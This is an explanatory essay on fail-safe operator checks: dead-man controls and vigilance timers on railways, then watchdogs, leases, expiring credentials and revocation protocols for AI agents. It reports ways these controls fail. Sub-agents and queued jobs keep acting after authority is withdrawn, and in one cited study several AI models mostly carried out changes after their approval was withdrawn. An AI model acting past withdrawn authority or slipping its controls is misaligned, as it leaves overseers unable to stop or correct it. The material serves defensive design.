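Even if he had let go of the lever, the timing would have been tight. At 79 km/h, a tram covers about 88 metres during the four-second alarm. It then needs another 55 to 61 metres of emergency braking, or more on slippery rails, to slow to 49 km/h. He would have had to release the lever nearly 150 metres before the curve, while still in the tunnel. The delay spares passengers a violent stop whenever a driver's hand slips, but it lengthens the distance the tram travels without a driver in control.

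A stiffer spring wouldn't have solved this, and RAIB notes that higher forces increase the risk of discomfort and strain injuries. Maintenance still mattered, because some controllers needed less than the minimum force, so an even lighter weight could have held them down. Staff found six of these once they began scheduled tests. Before the accident, they had to test the device only if a driver reported it faulty. All six still applied the brakes when released.

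Other railways have had the same problem with held controls. RAIB lists a derailment at Paddington in London in 1983, where an unconscious driver could have kept the pedal pressed, and one in the Bronx in New York in 2013, where the driver had reportedly fallen asleep and the device later passed its test. RAIB found that most of the world's trams and trains had no device that could reliably detect a driver's loss of awareness.

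After the accident, the Croydon tramway fitted each cab with a camera that watches the driver's eyes and face. If the driver's eyes close or turn away for too long, the system sounds an alarm and vibrates the seat. This is better evidence of attention than a held lever because it can respond within seconds and a resting arm can't satisfy it, but a driver can still look straight ahead while thinking about something else.

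Nine days before the accident, another driver took the same curve at more than 45 km/h, and his tram probably came close to tipping over. He had mistaken his position in the tunnel and braked late. A test of whether he was awake would not have caught that mistake, since he may have been paying close attention to the wrong place. The tramway later added automatic braking at high-risk locations, which would work in both cases because it responds to the tram's speed. In July 2023, a court fined Transport for London and the tram's operator a total of £14 million for health and safety offences.

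A train with automatic braking still needs the other devices, because a driver can collapse at a legal speed with a pedestrian on the line ahead. Automatic braking also needs equipment for each hazard it covers, and installing that equipment can take a long time, as it did in Sydney. A designer should therefore list the ways an operator could become unfit and the mistakes a fit operator could make, and check that some device will respond to each in time.

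| Design | What its signal proves | Detects an operator who | Misses an operator who |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring-loaded handle or pedal | Something is pressing it | Lets go, falls away or leaves | Slumps onto it, or dozes with a hand or foot in place |
| Pedal with a middle range | Something is pressing it with moderate force | Lets go, or slumps onto it with too much weight | Is unconscious with legs that happen to rest within the range |
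| Three-position enabling switch | Something, normally a hand, is gripping it moderately | Goes limp, lets go, or clenches in fright or from a shock | Grips it correctly but isn't watching the robot |
| Boat lanyard, properly worn | The wearer is close to the helm | Goes overboard or moves away | Faints or falls asleep at the helm |
| Mower lever | Something, normally a hand, is holding it | Lets go, falls or reaches for the blade | Holds on without noticing a bystander |
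| Vigilance device | The operator responded or used the controls recently | Stops responding for longer than the time allowed | Responds without attending, or collapses too soon before a hazard |
| Eye-tracking camera | The operator's eyes are open and facing the right way | Closes their eyes or looks away for too long | Looks ahead while daydreaming, or mistakes their location |
| Automatic speed control | Nothing about the operator | Goes too fast at a protected place, for any reason | Becomes incapacitated while within the speed limit |

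## Setting how often the operator must confirm

If a driver collapses just after answering a vigilance device, the train runs on uncontrolled until the next answer is due. A shorter interval limits how far it can go but interrupts the driver more often. In an eight-hour shift, a driver who must press a button every 30 seconds presses it 960 times, and an interval of 10 seconds raises that to 2,880. This repetition takes attention away from the track and can turn the press into a reflex. Approving an AI agent's requests all day may become a reflex in the same way.

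Frequent prompts also cause more false trips. Suppose an alert driver overlooks one prompt in 10,000 (an invented figure). The 30-second device then stops the train needlessly about once every ten shifts, and the 10-second device about once every three or four.

### How far a train runs on

Suppose a train is moving at 160 km/h (44.4 m/s) and its driver must respond every 30 seconds. The device gives a 5-second warning before it brakes, and braking slows the train at 0.8 m/s².

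1. The driver responds and collapses at once. The train runs at full speed for 35 seconds and covers 44.4 × 35, or about 1,560 metres.
2. The brakes come on, and the train needs another 44.4² / (2 × 0.8), or about 1,230 metres, to stop.

The train has gone nearly 2.8 kilometres in about a minute and a half. Each second the brakes take to build up force adds another 44 metres. A driver who collapses at a random moment is on average halfway through the interval, so the train covers only about 890 metres before the interval ends, but the designer has to plan for the worst case.

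In general, the time between confirmations, the length of the warning, the time the stopping mechanism takes to act and the stopping time must add up to less than the time harm takes to develop. Suppose a tank overflows 20 minutes after its inlet valve sticks open. If the warning lasts two minutes and a backup valve takes one minute to close, the operator must confirm at least every 17 minutes, and more often to leave a margin.

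For a train, it is easier to compare distances than times, because braking also delays its arrival at the hazard. The next table shows the longest safe interval at 160 km/h, calculated backwards from the hazard. The calculation includes the same 5-second warning and 2 seconds for the brakes to act.

| Distance to the hazard | Speed the train must be down to | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | Stopped | 32 seconds |
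| 2,000 m | 100 km/h, for a curve | 21 seconds |
| 2,000 m | Stopped | 10 seconds |
| 1,500 m | Stopped | None is short enough |

In the last row, the distance travelled during the warning and the brake delay alone exceeds the spare distance. Even if a device detected the collapse instantly and braked at once, stopping would take 1,230 metres. Hazards closer than that need protection that doesn't depend on the driver, such as automatic braking.

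### Timings on real railways

German-speaking railways call their vigilance device a Sifa, short for *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung*, or safety driving circuit. The German standard (VDE, 2016) covers four types, which differ in whether they measure time, distance or both, and in whether they prompt the driver. Rail Cargo Group's *Safety driving circuit or the dead man's handle* describes the freight operator's own routine, in which the driver stands on a pedal and briefly releases it every 30 seconds. A slumped body can't do that, but it could satisfy a pre-war German version that required only steady pressure (Gandolfo, 2025, *Sicherheitsgerichtete Entwicklung und Sicherheitsnachweis eines bahntechnischen SIL3-Systems am Beispiel einer Sicherheitsfahrschaltung*).

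Gandolfo also describes the Sifa 86, which East Germany's railway used. It shows a light at random intervals of 40 to 50 seconds, and the driver must respond by pressing a button. The driver must also respond after 800 metres, however little time has passed, or after 400 metres on vehicles with a top speed below 100 km/h. Above 72 km/h, a train covers 800 metres in less than 40 seconds, so the distance limit always comes first. At a steady speed, the demands then come at regular intervals, so the driver can anticipate them.

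European Union rules let the railway choose the interval. According to Gandolfo, maintenance staff must be able to set it anywhere from 5 to 60 seconds, and the device must warn the driver before registering inactivity. A single action held unchanged for more than 60 seconds also counts as inactivity, so resting a foot on the pedal doesn't work indefinitely.

US freight locomotives have a similar device called an alerter. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) sets its interval, in seconds, at 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour. This gives 40 seconds at 60 mph and 30 seconds at 80 mph. Below 20 mph, the interval must be between 110 and 130 seconds. An alarm sounds when the interval ends. On locomotives that entered service from June 2013, a visual signal must appear at least five seconds before the alarm. The rule does not specify how long the alarm may sound before the brakes apply,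 so anyone calculating the total distance has to add that time.

The formula allows the same distance at every speed, two-thirds of a mile (about 1,070 metres). The table compares the formula with a fixed 30-second timer and with the Sifa 86 on a faster vehicle.

| Speed | Fixed timer | Sifa 86, longest interval | US formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 30 s, 330 m | 50 s, 560 m | 97 s, 1,070 m |
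| 80 km/h | 30 s, 670 m | 36 s, 800 m | 48 s, 1,070 m |
| 120 km/h | 30 s, 1,000 m | 24 s, 800 m | 32 s, 1,070 m |
| 160 km/h | 30 s, 1,330 m | 18 s, 800 m | 24 s, 1,070 m |

Below 80 mph (129 km/h), the US formula lets a train travel further than the fixed timer does before the operator must confirm. It also allows a 10-second error either way, so an alerter at 80 mph may wait 40 seconds, during which the train covers about 1,430 metres. None of these schemes makes up for the longer braking distances at higher speeds. Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance, so if the interval shrinks only in proportion to speed, a fast train still travels further in total before stopping.

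China's traditional system uses a fixed interval. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2017) report in *Design of a Fatigue Detection System for High-Speed Trains* that the driver must press a pedal at least every 30 seconds and that the train brakes if the driver ignores the alarm for 7 seconds. At 300 km/h, a train would travel about 3.1 kilometres in those 37 seconds before it began to slow.

### Letting other actions reset the timer

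The US rule requires task-linked alerters, so ordinary use of the controls also restarts the timer. It lists six actions that do this: moving the throttle, the dynamic brake handle, the horn handle, the bell switch or the automatic brake valve, and releasing the locomotive's own brakes while the train's brakes stay on. At least three of the six must work as resets at all times, and the alerter must also have a manual reset.

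These resets greatly reduce how often the driver must press the button. In *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs*, Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues (2024) put locomotive engineers (the American term for train drivers) in a simulator for four to six hours each. The eight whose data they analysed pressed the alerter button an average of 36 times on the main part of the route. A fixed 30-second timer with no other resets would have required 480 to 720 presses over the full session.

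The designer has to make sure that a person performed the action that resets the timer. The US railway safety regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), addressed alerters that did not meet this condition in its notice *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015). A later FRA bulletin, Herrmann's *Technical Bulletin MP&E 18-01*, gave inspectors guidance on requiring a manual reset under the clause about the horn handle. If one press of the horn starts an automatic sequence of blasts, and each blast restarts the timer, the horn can keep the alerter quiet while the engineer sleeps.

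Each automatic reset also starts a full new interval, so a driver who opens the throttle and then faints gets the longest possible delay.

Vigilance timers need the same protection against faults as other trips. EKE-Electronics' *VCS* describes one that applies the brakes if it loses power. In the United States, crews must let the alerter time out and apply the locomotive's brakes before leaving the first terminal, according to the current text of the rule on FindLaw. This tests the whole path from timer to brake, which pressing the reset button would not do.

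### Answering while drowsy

German researchers Peter, Fuchs and colleagues (1983), in *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit*, tested the Sifa's main assumption, that a driver who operates it correctly is alert. They used an electroencephalogram (EEG) to record the brain activity of people trained on the device as they operated it in a laboratory under conditions that reduced their alertness. Sample recordings showed periods of low alertness in which participants still operated the device properly.

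The team suggested that a trained driver's brain becomes just alert enough to make the movement, in time with the Sifa cycle, and then becomes drowsy again. If so, a regular interval would help a drowsy driver keep responding, and random prompts might be harder to answer. The recordings are good evidence that drivers can respond while drowsy, but the explanation is only a hypothesis. The team did not measure how closely drowsiness and Sifa errors were linked, leaving that for a later paper.

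Peter, Cassel and colleagues (1990) compared 12 train drivers who knew the Sifa well with 12 truck drivers. They again used EEG under extremely monotonous conditions and recorded marked drops in alertness. Neither experiment can show how often this happens in a working cab, where the driver has to read signals and stop at stations, and the floor moves. The equipment was also German and decades old, although the task, a small movement every half minute or so, has hardly changed.

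### Answering by reflex

An alert driver can also acknowledge a warning without thinking. Ozdemir and colleagues describe research by Pasquini, Rizzo and Save (2004) on Italian trains that passed stop signals. In one case, a driver missed a stop signal even though he had to press a button to acknowledge an audible warning. The researchers found that many experienced drivers kept a finger on the button and silenced the sound without looking at the display that explained it. They attributed this habit to warnings that were often uninformative or inaccurate.

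This evidence comes from an accident case and observations of drivers, not a controlled comparison, so it doesn't show how often drivers press the button by reflex. Drivers also used the Italian button to acknowledge a signal warning, which they needed to understand. A vigilance prompt contains no such information, so a reflex press does less harm there.

### Getting used to the alarm

People who hear an alarm repeatedly may also respond to it more slowly over time, which psychologists call habituation. Ozdemir and colleagues looked for this in their FRA-funded simulator study. Nine engineers drove a freight route with an ordinary alerter, and the researchers discarded the first engineer's data as a trial run. At intervals, the simulator played an unfamiliar tone. If the engineers had become habituated, they should have answered the alerter more slowly just before the new tone than just after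 it.

Responses did not get faster when the alerter's tone changed. The last response before a new tone took 3.52 seconds on average and the first one after it took 3.75, an increase too small to be statistically significant. Across 288 responses, the average time was 3.66 seconds, and nobody let the alerter run out.

This is weak evidence that habituation doesn't happen. The engineers were on an unfamiliar route with researchers watching, and several said they were more attentive than at work. They could also hear up to 13 extra sounds per session from the experimenter's laptop, and these may have interrupted the repetition that habituation needs. The researchers recommended repeating the work on real locomotives.

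The measurement also doesn't capture the reflex problem, because a driver with a finger already on the button will answer quickly. Another result from the same study is more informative: the engineers answered every alerter but missed nine of the 68 unfamiliar tones, which they had to report by pressing a different button. They were often busy with something else when they missed them. The comparison is rough, because the alerter keeps sounding until somebody answers it and the tones did not.

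### Replacing the button with a camera

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes could check continuously without interrupting the driver. Dunn, Miller and colleagues (2026) tested this idea for the FRA in *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Automated or Partially Automated Locomotives*. Nine passenger-train engineers drove a simulated night run, designed to be dull, that took about two hours in each direction. A single camera on the console tracked their heads, eyelids and gaze, and five engineers also wore eye-tracking glasses.

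The camera recorded 39 eye closures longer than five seconds and five longer than ten. If those records are right, a camera could detect closures of that length, most of which a 30-second timer would miss. At the run's speed of 80 mph, a train travels about 360 metres in ten seconds.

But the camera often lost track of the engineers because they leaned back, stood up and moved around, especially as they tired and tried to stay awake. The longest period of poor tracking lasted more than four minutes, and the system could not distinguish a tracking failure from an engineer who had collapsed out of view. A designer would therefore have to decide whether the train should brake when the camera loses the engineer's face. If it braked after 35 seconds without a face, it would have stopped in at least seven of the 16 runs for which the study gives a figure, although nobody had collapsed. If it did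 not brake, the system would miss an engineer lying on the floor.

Records of inattention were even less reliable. The camera tracked pupils poorly for more than half of every engineer's session. It recorded 64 spells longer than ten seconds in which the engineer seemed to be looking away from the track, but in 58 of them the engineer was also wearing the glasses, whose infrared lights may have interfered with the camera. The glasses themselves lost one engineer's pupils for nearly five minutes, and a pair that had slipped falsely recorded an eye closure of more than three minutes.

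Dunn and colleagues concluded that neither system was ready for real cabs. Their study was a small pilot that tested one product of each type and did not check either against an independent measure of alertness such as EEG. It can't show that cameras in general will fail, and Croydon's trams already use one. Using several cameras would probably solve much of the tracking problem, but it would cost more. Drivers may object to constant filming, particularly if managers can use the recordings against them.

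For now, a camera makes more sense as an addition to the timer. SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, describes Niki Mok's proposal to add one to the vigilance system on Britain's main lines. When the camera detects closed eyes, the system can warn the driver without waiting for the timer. When the camera can't detect the driver's face, the system can prompt the driver to press a button and brake the train only if the driver doesn't. Open eyes should not extend the timer's interval, since they don't prove that the driver is paying attention.

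### What an imperfect timer still catches

Supporters of vigilance devices can reply that this evidence doesn't address the most important danger, which is a driver dying or losing consciousness. The drowsy drivers in the German laboratory and the Italian drivers with a finger on the button could all still move. A dead or unconscious driver can't keep releasing and pressing a pedal, however automatic the habit had become, so the device will stop the train, provided the train doesn't reach a hazard first. A vigilance device would probably have stopped the train at Waterfall.

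The reply is convincing, so the designer should set the interval from the stopping calculation for a driver who has completely collapsed. A shorter interval, meant to keep drivers attentive, would add interruptions and false trips, and none of these studies shows that it would improve attention. Drowsiness and inattention need other measures, such as better rosters, cameras and automatic speed control.

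The reply holds only if the railway doesn't treat a working timer as proof that its drivers are fit, which is how Sydney's railway treated its dead-man pedal. The railway also needs a plan for what happens after the train stops. Zhang and colleagues point out that when a lone driver is unfit, nobody else on board can restart the train. The EU rules therefore require the device to make its result available to other systems, such as the radio, so that someone outside the train can learn that the driver has stopped responding.

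## Making software authority expire unless it is renewed

A driver who stops answering a vigilance device may have collapsed. A program can also stop responding, because it has crashed or is stuck in a loop, and engineers handle this in much the same way.

A watchdog timer is a counter, usually in separate hardware, that counts down towards zero. A healthy program keeps resetting it. If the program hangs, the resets stop, the counter reaches zero and the watchdog restarts the processor. However, a background routine may keep resetting the counter while the main program is stuck, much as the locomotive horn kept an alerter quiet. The program should therefore reset the counter only after completing a full cycle of its real work.

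A heartbeat does a similar job between machines. A program sends a message at regular intervals, and a monitor elsewhere treats its absence as a fault. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for AI agents. Each agent declares its interval, and the monitor marks it unreachable when the messages stop. The draft, which no standards body has endorsed, treats being alive as only one part of an agent's condition, because a live agent can be making no progress or be in quarantine after a safety filter flagged it.

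The program sends these messages to whoever is watching. They show that the program is running, but not that anyone still wants it to. An agent whose owner left the company last month can keep sending normal heartbeats indefinitely. For authority to expire unless it is renewed, whoever grants it has to send the renewal messages to the program that uses it.

### A lease, step by step

In 1989, Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed the lease, a permission that expires unless renewed, for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. While a computer held a lease on a file, the server would not let anyone else change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer crashed, the server only had to wait for the lease to expire before allowing the change.

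*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) applies leases to AI agents that run simulations on supercomputing clusters. Each simulation runs as many parallel processes, called ranks. A small supervisor program runs alongside each rank, and a group of coordinator machines keeps a shared record of the leases.

1. **Grant.** The supervisor sends a signed, numbered heartbeat that includes a hardware device's report on whether anyone has tampered with the machine. If the report is clean, the coordinators record a lease.
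2. **Use.** The rank may take reversible actions at any time, but it needs a live lease for an irreversible one, such as calling an outside service.
3. **Renewal.** The supervisor sends another heartbeat with a higher number. The coordinators reject numbers they have already seen, so nobody can obtain a lease by replaying an old message.
4. **Expiry.** The supervisor checks the lease every tenth of a second and pauses the rank if the lease has run out.
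5. **Refusal.** A rank that asks to act without a live lease gets a refusal and a reason, such as "expired". If a new lease arrives, the supervisor lets the rank continue. If the coordinators have expelled the machine, the supervisor kills the rank.

The coordinators also cancel every lease whenever the rules or the membership change, so no rank keeps working under an old policy.

The supervisor can also fail. In an early version, 15 ranks kept running after an attack killed their supervisors, because the supervisors had moved the ranks into separate process groups that the cluster's launcher did not clean up. Metere fixed this and reports that twelve live attacks on the later version all ended with the ranks stopped or denied permission. Metere's company, Enclawed, makes the system and ran these tests.

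A lease can also cover a single command. *HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a smart-home prototype in which a managing agent needs a new lease for each change to a device. The lease names the agent, the device, the permitted settings and the expiry time, and the software attached to the device checks it. The prototype rejected all five expired or invalid leases in a live demonstration and made no false rejections, though it had only four agents and about ten devices.

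In the cluster, renewal is automatic for any machine that reports itself clean. Renewal shows that the coordinators are working and have not expelled the machine. Because no person does the renewing, it doesn't show that anyone still wants the simulation.

### Why the holder must stop first

A program that holds a lease of, say, 30 seconds counts that time separately from the machine that issued the lease, and messages between the two take time to arrive.

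| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The program sends its request |
| 12:00:02 | The issuer grants the lease and expects it to end at 12:00:32 |
| 12:00:05 | The grant reaches the program |

If the program counts 30 seconds from the grant's arrival, it stops at 12:00:35. For three seconds it acts on a lease that has expired by the issuer's count. The issuer may already have given the task to another agent or told the operator that this one has stopped.

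If the program counts from the moment it sent the request, it stops at 12:00:30. The issuer cannot grant a request before the program sends it, so the program stops first however slow the network is, as long as both clocks run at the same rate. A clock that runs 1% slow would stretch 30 seconds to 30.3, so the program also subtracts a margin. Metere gives the rule as:

expiry = time the heartbeat was sent + length of the lease − margin

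With a one-second margin, the program stops at 12:00:29. It uses only its own clock, so the two machines don't have to agree on the time of day. That clock must be monotonic, meaning that nobody can set it back.

The rule leaves one gap, because a program can check its lease, freeze for ten seconds while the computer does something else, and then send its request after the lease has ended. No fixed margin covers a freeze of unknown length, so the service that carries out the request also has to check the program's authority.

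### Lost messages and false trips

Suppose an issuer sends a renewal every 10 seconds and the network independently loses 1% of them. A program that trips on one missed renewal will then trip falsely once every 100 messages on average, or about every 17 minutes.

Three losses in a row are much rarer. The average wait is 100 + 100² + 100³ = 1,010,100 messages, or about 117 days.

| Misses in a row before the trip | Average time between false trips | Delay before a genuine trip |
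|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 minutes | Up to 10 seconds |
| 2 | 28 hours | Up to 20 seconds |
| 3 | 117 days | Up to 30 seconds |
| 4 | 32 years | Up to 40 seconds |

A real system also has to wait a little for messages that are late but not lost. If each renewal needs a request and a reply, either can go missing, and the average time between false trips falls from 117 days to about 15. In a fleet of 1,000 agents that each average 117 days, one trips falsely about every three hours.

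All these figures assume that message losses are independent. Network outages break this assumption, since a router that restarts for 30 seconds loses three messages in a row. If the network still loses 1% of messages overall, but the message after each loss has a 50% chance of being lost too, three misses in a row happen about every 2.2 hours instead of every 117 days.

An outage also stops every agent behind the same router at once, which is a common-cause failure. Allowing a fourth or fifth miss helps only if the extra time outlasts the outage, and it lets an agent that should stop run longer. Measured outage lengths are therefore a better guide to this setting than the average loss rate.

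The lease issuer can fail too. Metere's three-coordinator group needs all three to agree, and in a live run it stopped renewing leases because one machine had joined before it was ready. A group of four can keep working with one coordinator down, and a group of ten with three down. Because some false trips will still happen, an agent should be able to stop without leaving its work half done. Metere's supervisor lets a program check its lease before it starts writing a file, so the program can avoid being frozen partway through.

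### Short-lived credentials

A lease works only if the holder, or a supervisor beside it, obeys it. With a short-lived credential, the service that the program calls enforces the time limit instead. The program sends a digital token with each request, and the service rejects the token once it expires. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts such tokens with static credentials, which last as long as the agent's session.

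Expiry limits how long a stolen token can be used but doesn't prevent its use. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that anyone who captures an ordinary bearer token can use it. A token tied to a secret key instead requires a fresh signature with that key for every request.

The service, or a separate record it checks, should track when permissions expire, because a language model can't be relied on to do so. In a test reported in *ResidualAuth* (2026), the model Qwen3.6 answered only 14 of 32 pairs of expiry questions correctly when it worked from its own running notes of who had permission, but all 32 when it had an exact ledger of the permissions.

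*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a coding agent that starts 50 sub-agents, each with a token valid for an hour. The operator shuts down the main agent after seeing it produce faulty code, but the sub-agents can keep publishing code until their tokens expire.

In Deochake's remedy, the parent agent issues a signed heartbeat every 10 seconds. A sub-agent must attach a recent one whenever it identifies itself to a service. The service verifies the signature and uses its own clock to check the heartbeat's age, so it doesn't need to contact a central server. When the parent stops, its last heartbeat soon becomes too old and the sub-agents lose access. These heartbeats pass from parent to sub-agent, so they carry authority, unlike the liveness messages that a monitor collects.

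The longest delay is the age at which services reject a heartbeat, plus the interval between heartbeats, plus any difference between the clocks. With the recommended settings, this is about 40 seconds. Deochake describes this as a 90-fold improvement, measured against a one-hour token. The improvement over the five-minute certificates that the paper also considers is about 7.5-fold.

The paper offers a working prototype and mathematical proofs of the time limit. In a test with 49 GPT-4o-mini agents at four levels, authority ended within the calculated time. The proofs assume that clocks stay closely synchronized and that nobody steals the parent's signing key. A thief with the key could produce valid heartbeats indefinitely. The system also relies on someone noticing a problem and stopping the parent. If everyone forgets about the parent, it keeps renewing its children's authority.

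A fast agent can do a lot of damage if its credential still works after someone withdraws its authority. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) calculates how many actions it could take by multiplying its speed by how long its credential lasts. At 100 actions a second, a 60-second credential permits up to 6,000 actions after the withdrawal. Parakhin proposes limiting the number of uses instead. With a limit of 50, the agent has to ask again after at most 50 more actions, however fast it works.

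Parakhin's simulation gave exactly 6,000 and 50 in every run, which confirms the arithmetic but is weak evidence about real systems. A limit on uses works badly for slow agents, since one that acts once a day could keep its authority for 50 days. A credential that expires after a set time or a set number of uses, whichever comes first, limits both fast and slow agents.

### What keeps running after expiry

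A train's brakes stop everything on board along with the train, but a software agent may already have started work on other machines. When the agent's lease expires, that work won't stop unless something on those machines checks the lease.

| Left behind | Example | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A request already sent | A payment instruction in transit | The bank's system checks the authority just before paying |
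| A queued job | A software update scheduled for tonight | The scheduler checks the authority before starting the job |
| Another valid token | A token obtained with the expired one | A short life of its own, or an issuer that cancels dependent tokens |
| A sub-agent | A worker on another company's server | A lease that depends on the parent's |
| A finished action | An email that has reached its reader | Nothing; someone has to deal with the consequences |

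Sub-processes on the same machine can also keep running after an agent is paused. In Metere's cluster, an agent could launch a simulation outside the agent's process group, so a pause signal sent to the group would not have stopped the simulation. The supervisor now finds and pauses every process descended from the agent.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, ask how an operator could know that nothing is left of a cancelled task. In their example, a controller cancels a task, withdraws its token and detects that its process has exited. All three steps succeed, but the task had already placed a message in a queue, and a remote worker acts on it later.

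The protocol gives each original grant of authority a version number. To end a grant, the operator retires the number, which prevents anyone from issuing new permissions under it. Every service then installs a fence, a check that rejects any action relying on the retired number. The services also account for messages in transit, because a job can be on its way from one service to another while both have empty queues. The protocol reports the authority as ended only when all this evidence is complete. If a service gives no usable evidence, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting alone never changes it to success.

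Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol is correct if it covers every service and every route. Their prototype produced the expected result in all 17 test cases. In three runs without a fence, a job that was already scheduled still took effect. Two of those runs only cancelled the task, and the other only retired the number. In four other runs, including one after a restart, the fence blocked the job. The tests used no real outside services, so they don't show whether companies would install the fences or how well the protocol would work across them.

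A command to withdraw authority can also fail to arrive. Liu, Yu and Zhang tested this in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) with eight gateways, programs that stand between agents and their tools. An identity server sent the withdrawal to two receivers, each of which was meant to pass it to four gateways. The researchers blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways. That receiver still accepted and stored the message, so the sender's records looked normal, but the four gateways it served let through all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total.

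The share of about half follows from the design of the test and doesn't predict how often this happens in practice. In another test with a live agent, the gateways that missed the withdrawal let through 344 calls, which made 145 changes to files and databases. When the withdrawal reached the gateways, they refused all 31 later calls. Permissions that expired at the gateways would have ended without any message, though the same blocked connection could then have cut off agents that were still authorised.

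### Checking authority at the moment of action

An agent may read an approval, spend ten minutes preparing a change and submit it after someone has withdrawn the approval. Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* that the service should check the approval and make the change in one indivisible step, so that no one can withdraw the approval between the two.

The service also has to check that its pieces of evidence refer to the same thing. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a document. Someone then edits the document, creating version 8, and the manager approves the change to that version but later withdraws the second approval. A service that separately checks whether there is a live approval and whether version 8 is current will allow the change, even though the only live approval is for version 7.

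Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories from three agent products already in use. In five, an approval stayed in effect after the facts behind it had changed, such as when a script was rewritten. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did. Expiry would do little about those 12, because the agent could take the unapproved action while its approval was still in effect.

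The study also tested whether five AI models would respect a withdrawn approval when their instructions stated the rule. With a timely notice, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorised changes, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five mostly went ahead with the changes, even when they had a tool that would have shown them the withdrawal. This is a strong reason to have the service check approvals itself.

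In a set of programming tasks, agents tried to publish code after someone had withdrawn approval. A service that checked only the version of the code accepted all 12 attempts, while one that also checked the approval accepted none. The extra check took less than a millisecond on average. Santos-Grueiro used a proof-checking program to verify the rules mathematically, but the guarantee holds only if the approval records are trustworthy and every change passes through the check.

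Authority can end with a task instead of at a set time. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a prototype that gives a coding agent access to a file for one part of a job and removes the access when that part ends, for example because the tests pass. PORTICO rejected all ten later attempts to reuse old permissions, while a comparison system that granted the same permissions but never withdrew them allowed all ten.

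Removing access when a task finishes limits it more closely than a timer does, but a task that never finishes keeps its access, so a time limit is still useful as a backup. PORTICO handled requests one at a time in these tests. A system that handles several at once has to check access again just before each action, or an action it has already permitted can still go through after the access ends.

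### Agents with more than one source of authority

When an agent's authority expires, stopping every sub-agent below it can interrupt work that another agent still authorises. Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent both authorise the same document agent, which in turn authorises a translation agent. If the scheduling agent withdraws its permission, the document and translation agents should keep working for the billing agent.

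Under the rule in *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), an agent in such cases loses its authority only if every chain of permission leading to it passed through the permission that ended. The system has to consider simultaneous withdrawals together. If the scheduling and billing agents both withdraw permission, a system that checks each withdrawal separately will find another valid chain each time and stop no agents.

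The researchers proved the rule with graph theory and tested their prototype on 500 recorded runs of agent workflows, where it was correct every time. In 320 cases, stopping everything downstream would have cut off a shared agent that still had authority from elsewhere. The runs came from 25 combinations of workflow and input that the researchers chose, so they don't show how common sharing is. The rule suits systems in which one authoriser is enough, but it would need changing where two people must approve. VERA determines which agents should lose authority but relies on other systems to deliver that decision.

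An agent that keeps its authority through one route should not use that authority to finish work begun under another route. In the example, the document agent must drop the scheduling job unless the billing agent's permission also covers it. Zhu and Wang's protocol requires a recorded switch of authority before such work can continue.

Agents that copy or rewrite themselves make this harder. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), Zhu and Wang describe an agent allowed to spend 100 units that produces two successors. If each inherits the full permission, together they can spend 200. A successor that was offline when someone withdrew the original permission may also come back online with a saved copy of it. Zhu and Wang propose dividing the budget among the successors and checking an agent's whole ancestry before each protected action. Their proofs again assume that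 every such action passes through the check, and the prototype has passed only a limited set of replayed cases.

With ordinary leases, delays can also accumulate along a chain of sub-agents. If each agent can give the one below it a full 30-second lease just before its own lease expires, the agent at the fourth level may continue for two minutes after the first renewal fails. A designer can prevent this by making every sub-agent's lease end no later than its parent's.

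## Requiring people to renew an AI agent's authority

Programs can renew most of the leases described above automatically. Human renewal requires a person to deliberately extend an AI agent's authority for a further period. If that person is ill, has left the company or has forgotten the agent exists, the authority expires.

The designer of a renewal system has to decide what each renewal keeps active, who gives it, how long it lasts and what happens when it expires. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. Each renewal could keep active the agent's permission to make payments through the bank. The finance clerk on duty gives it, with a named deputy as backup, and it lasts for four hours or £20,000 of payments, whichever comes first. After that, the bank refuses new payments, but the agent can still match invoices to orders while it waits for somebody to renew its permission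 or shut it down.

### What could lapse

An agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, called a harness in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). The model chooses the next step and the harness carries it out. The two often run on different companies' computers, so there are several places to cut an agent off.

| What lapses | What enforces it | What stops | What keeps running |
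|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | A supervisor program on the same machine | The harness, which takes no further steps | Sub-agents and queued jobs elsewhere; anyone using a copied token |
| Its credentials | Each service the agent calls | New requests to those services | The agent's work on local files; sessions that a service checks only at login |
| Its network access | A firewall or proxy outside the agent's control | Messages in and out, including those to a model hosted elsewhere | Scripts already running on the machine; jobs the agent started on other machines |
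| Its computing hardware | A security module on the chip | Every program that uses the chip | Copies on other chips; jobs the agent started on other machines |

For the payment agent, credentials are the best place to start, because the bank enforces the expiry on computers that the agent doesn't control. If the company only stopped the process, a payment scheduled for Friday would still go out. Cutting the network also prevents the agent from leaking data, but staff may then be unable to tell how far the agent had got. The company can use all three, with the credentials expiring first and the process ending last.

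### Operating licences for chips

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed operating licences for AI chips. A security module on each chip would check for up-to-date firmware (the chip's built-in software) and, where the rules require one, a valid licence. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from operating. The main purpose was to enforce export controls, since a smuggled chip would stop working if nobody renewed its licence before it expired.

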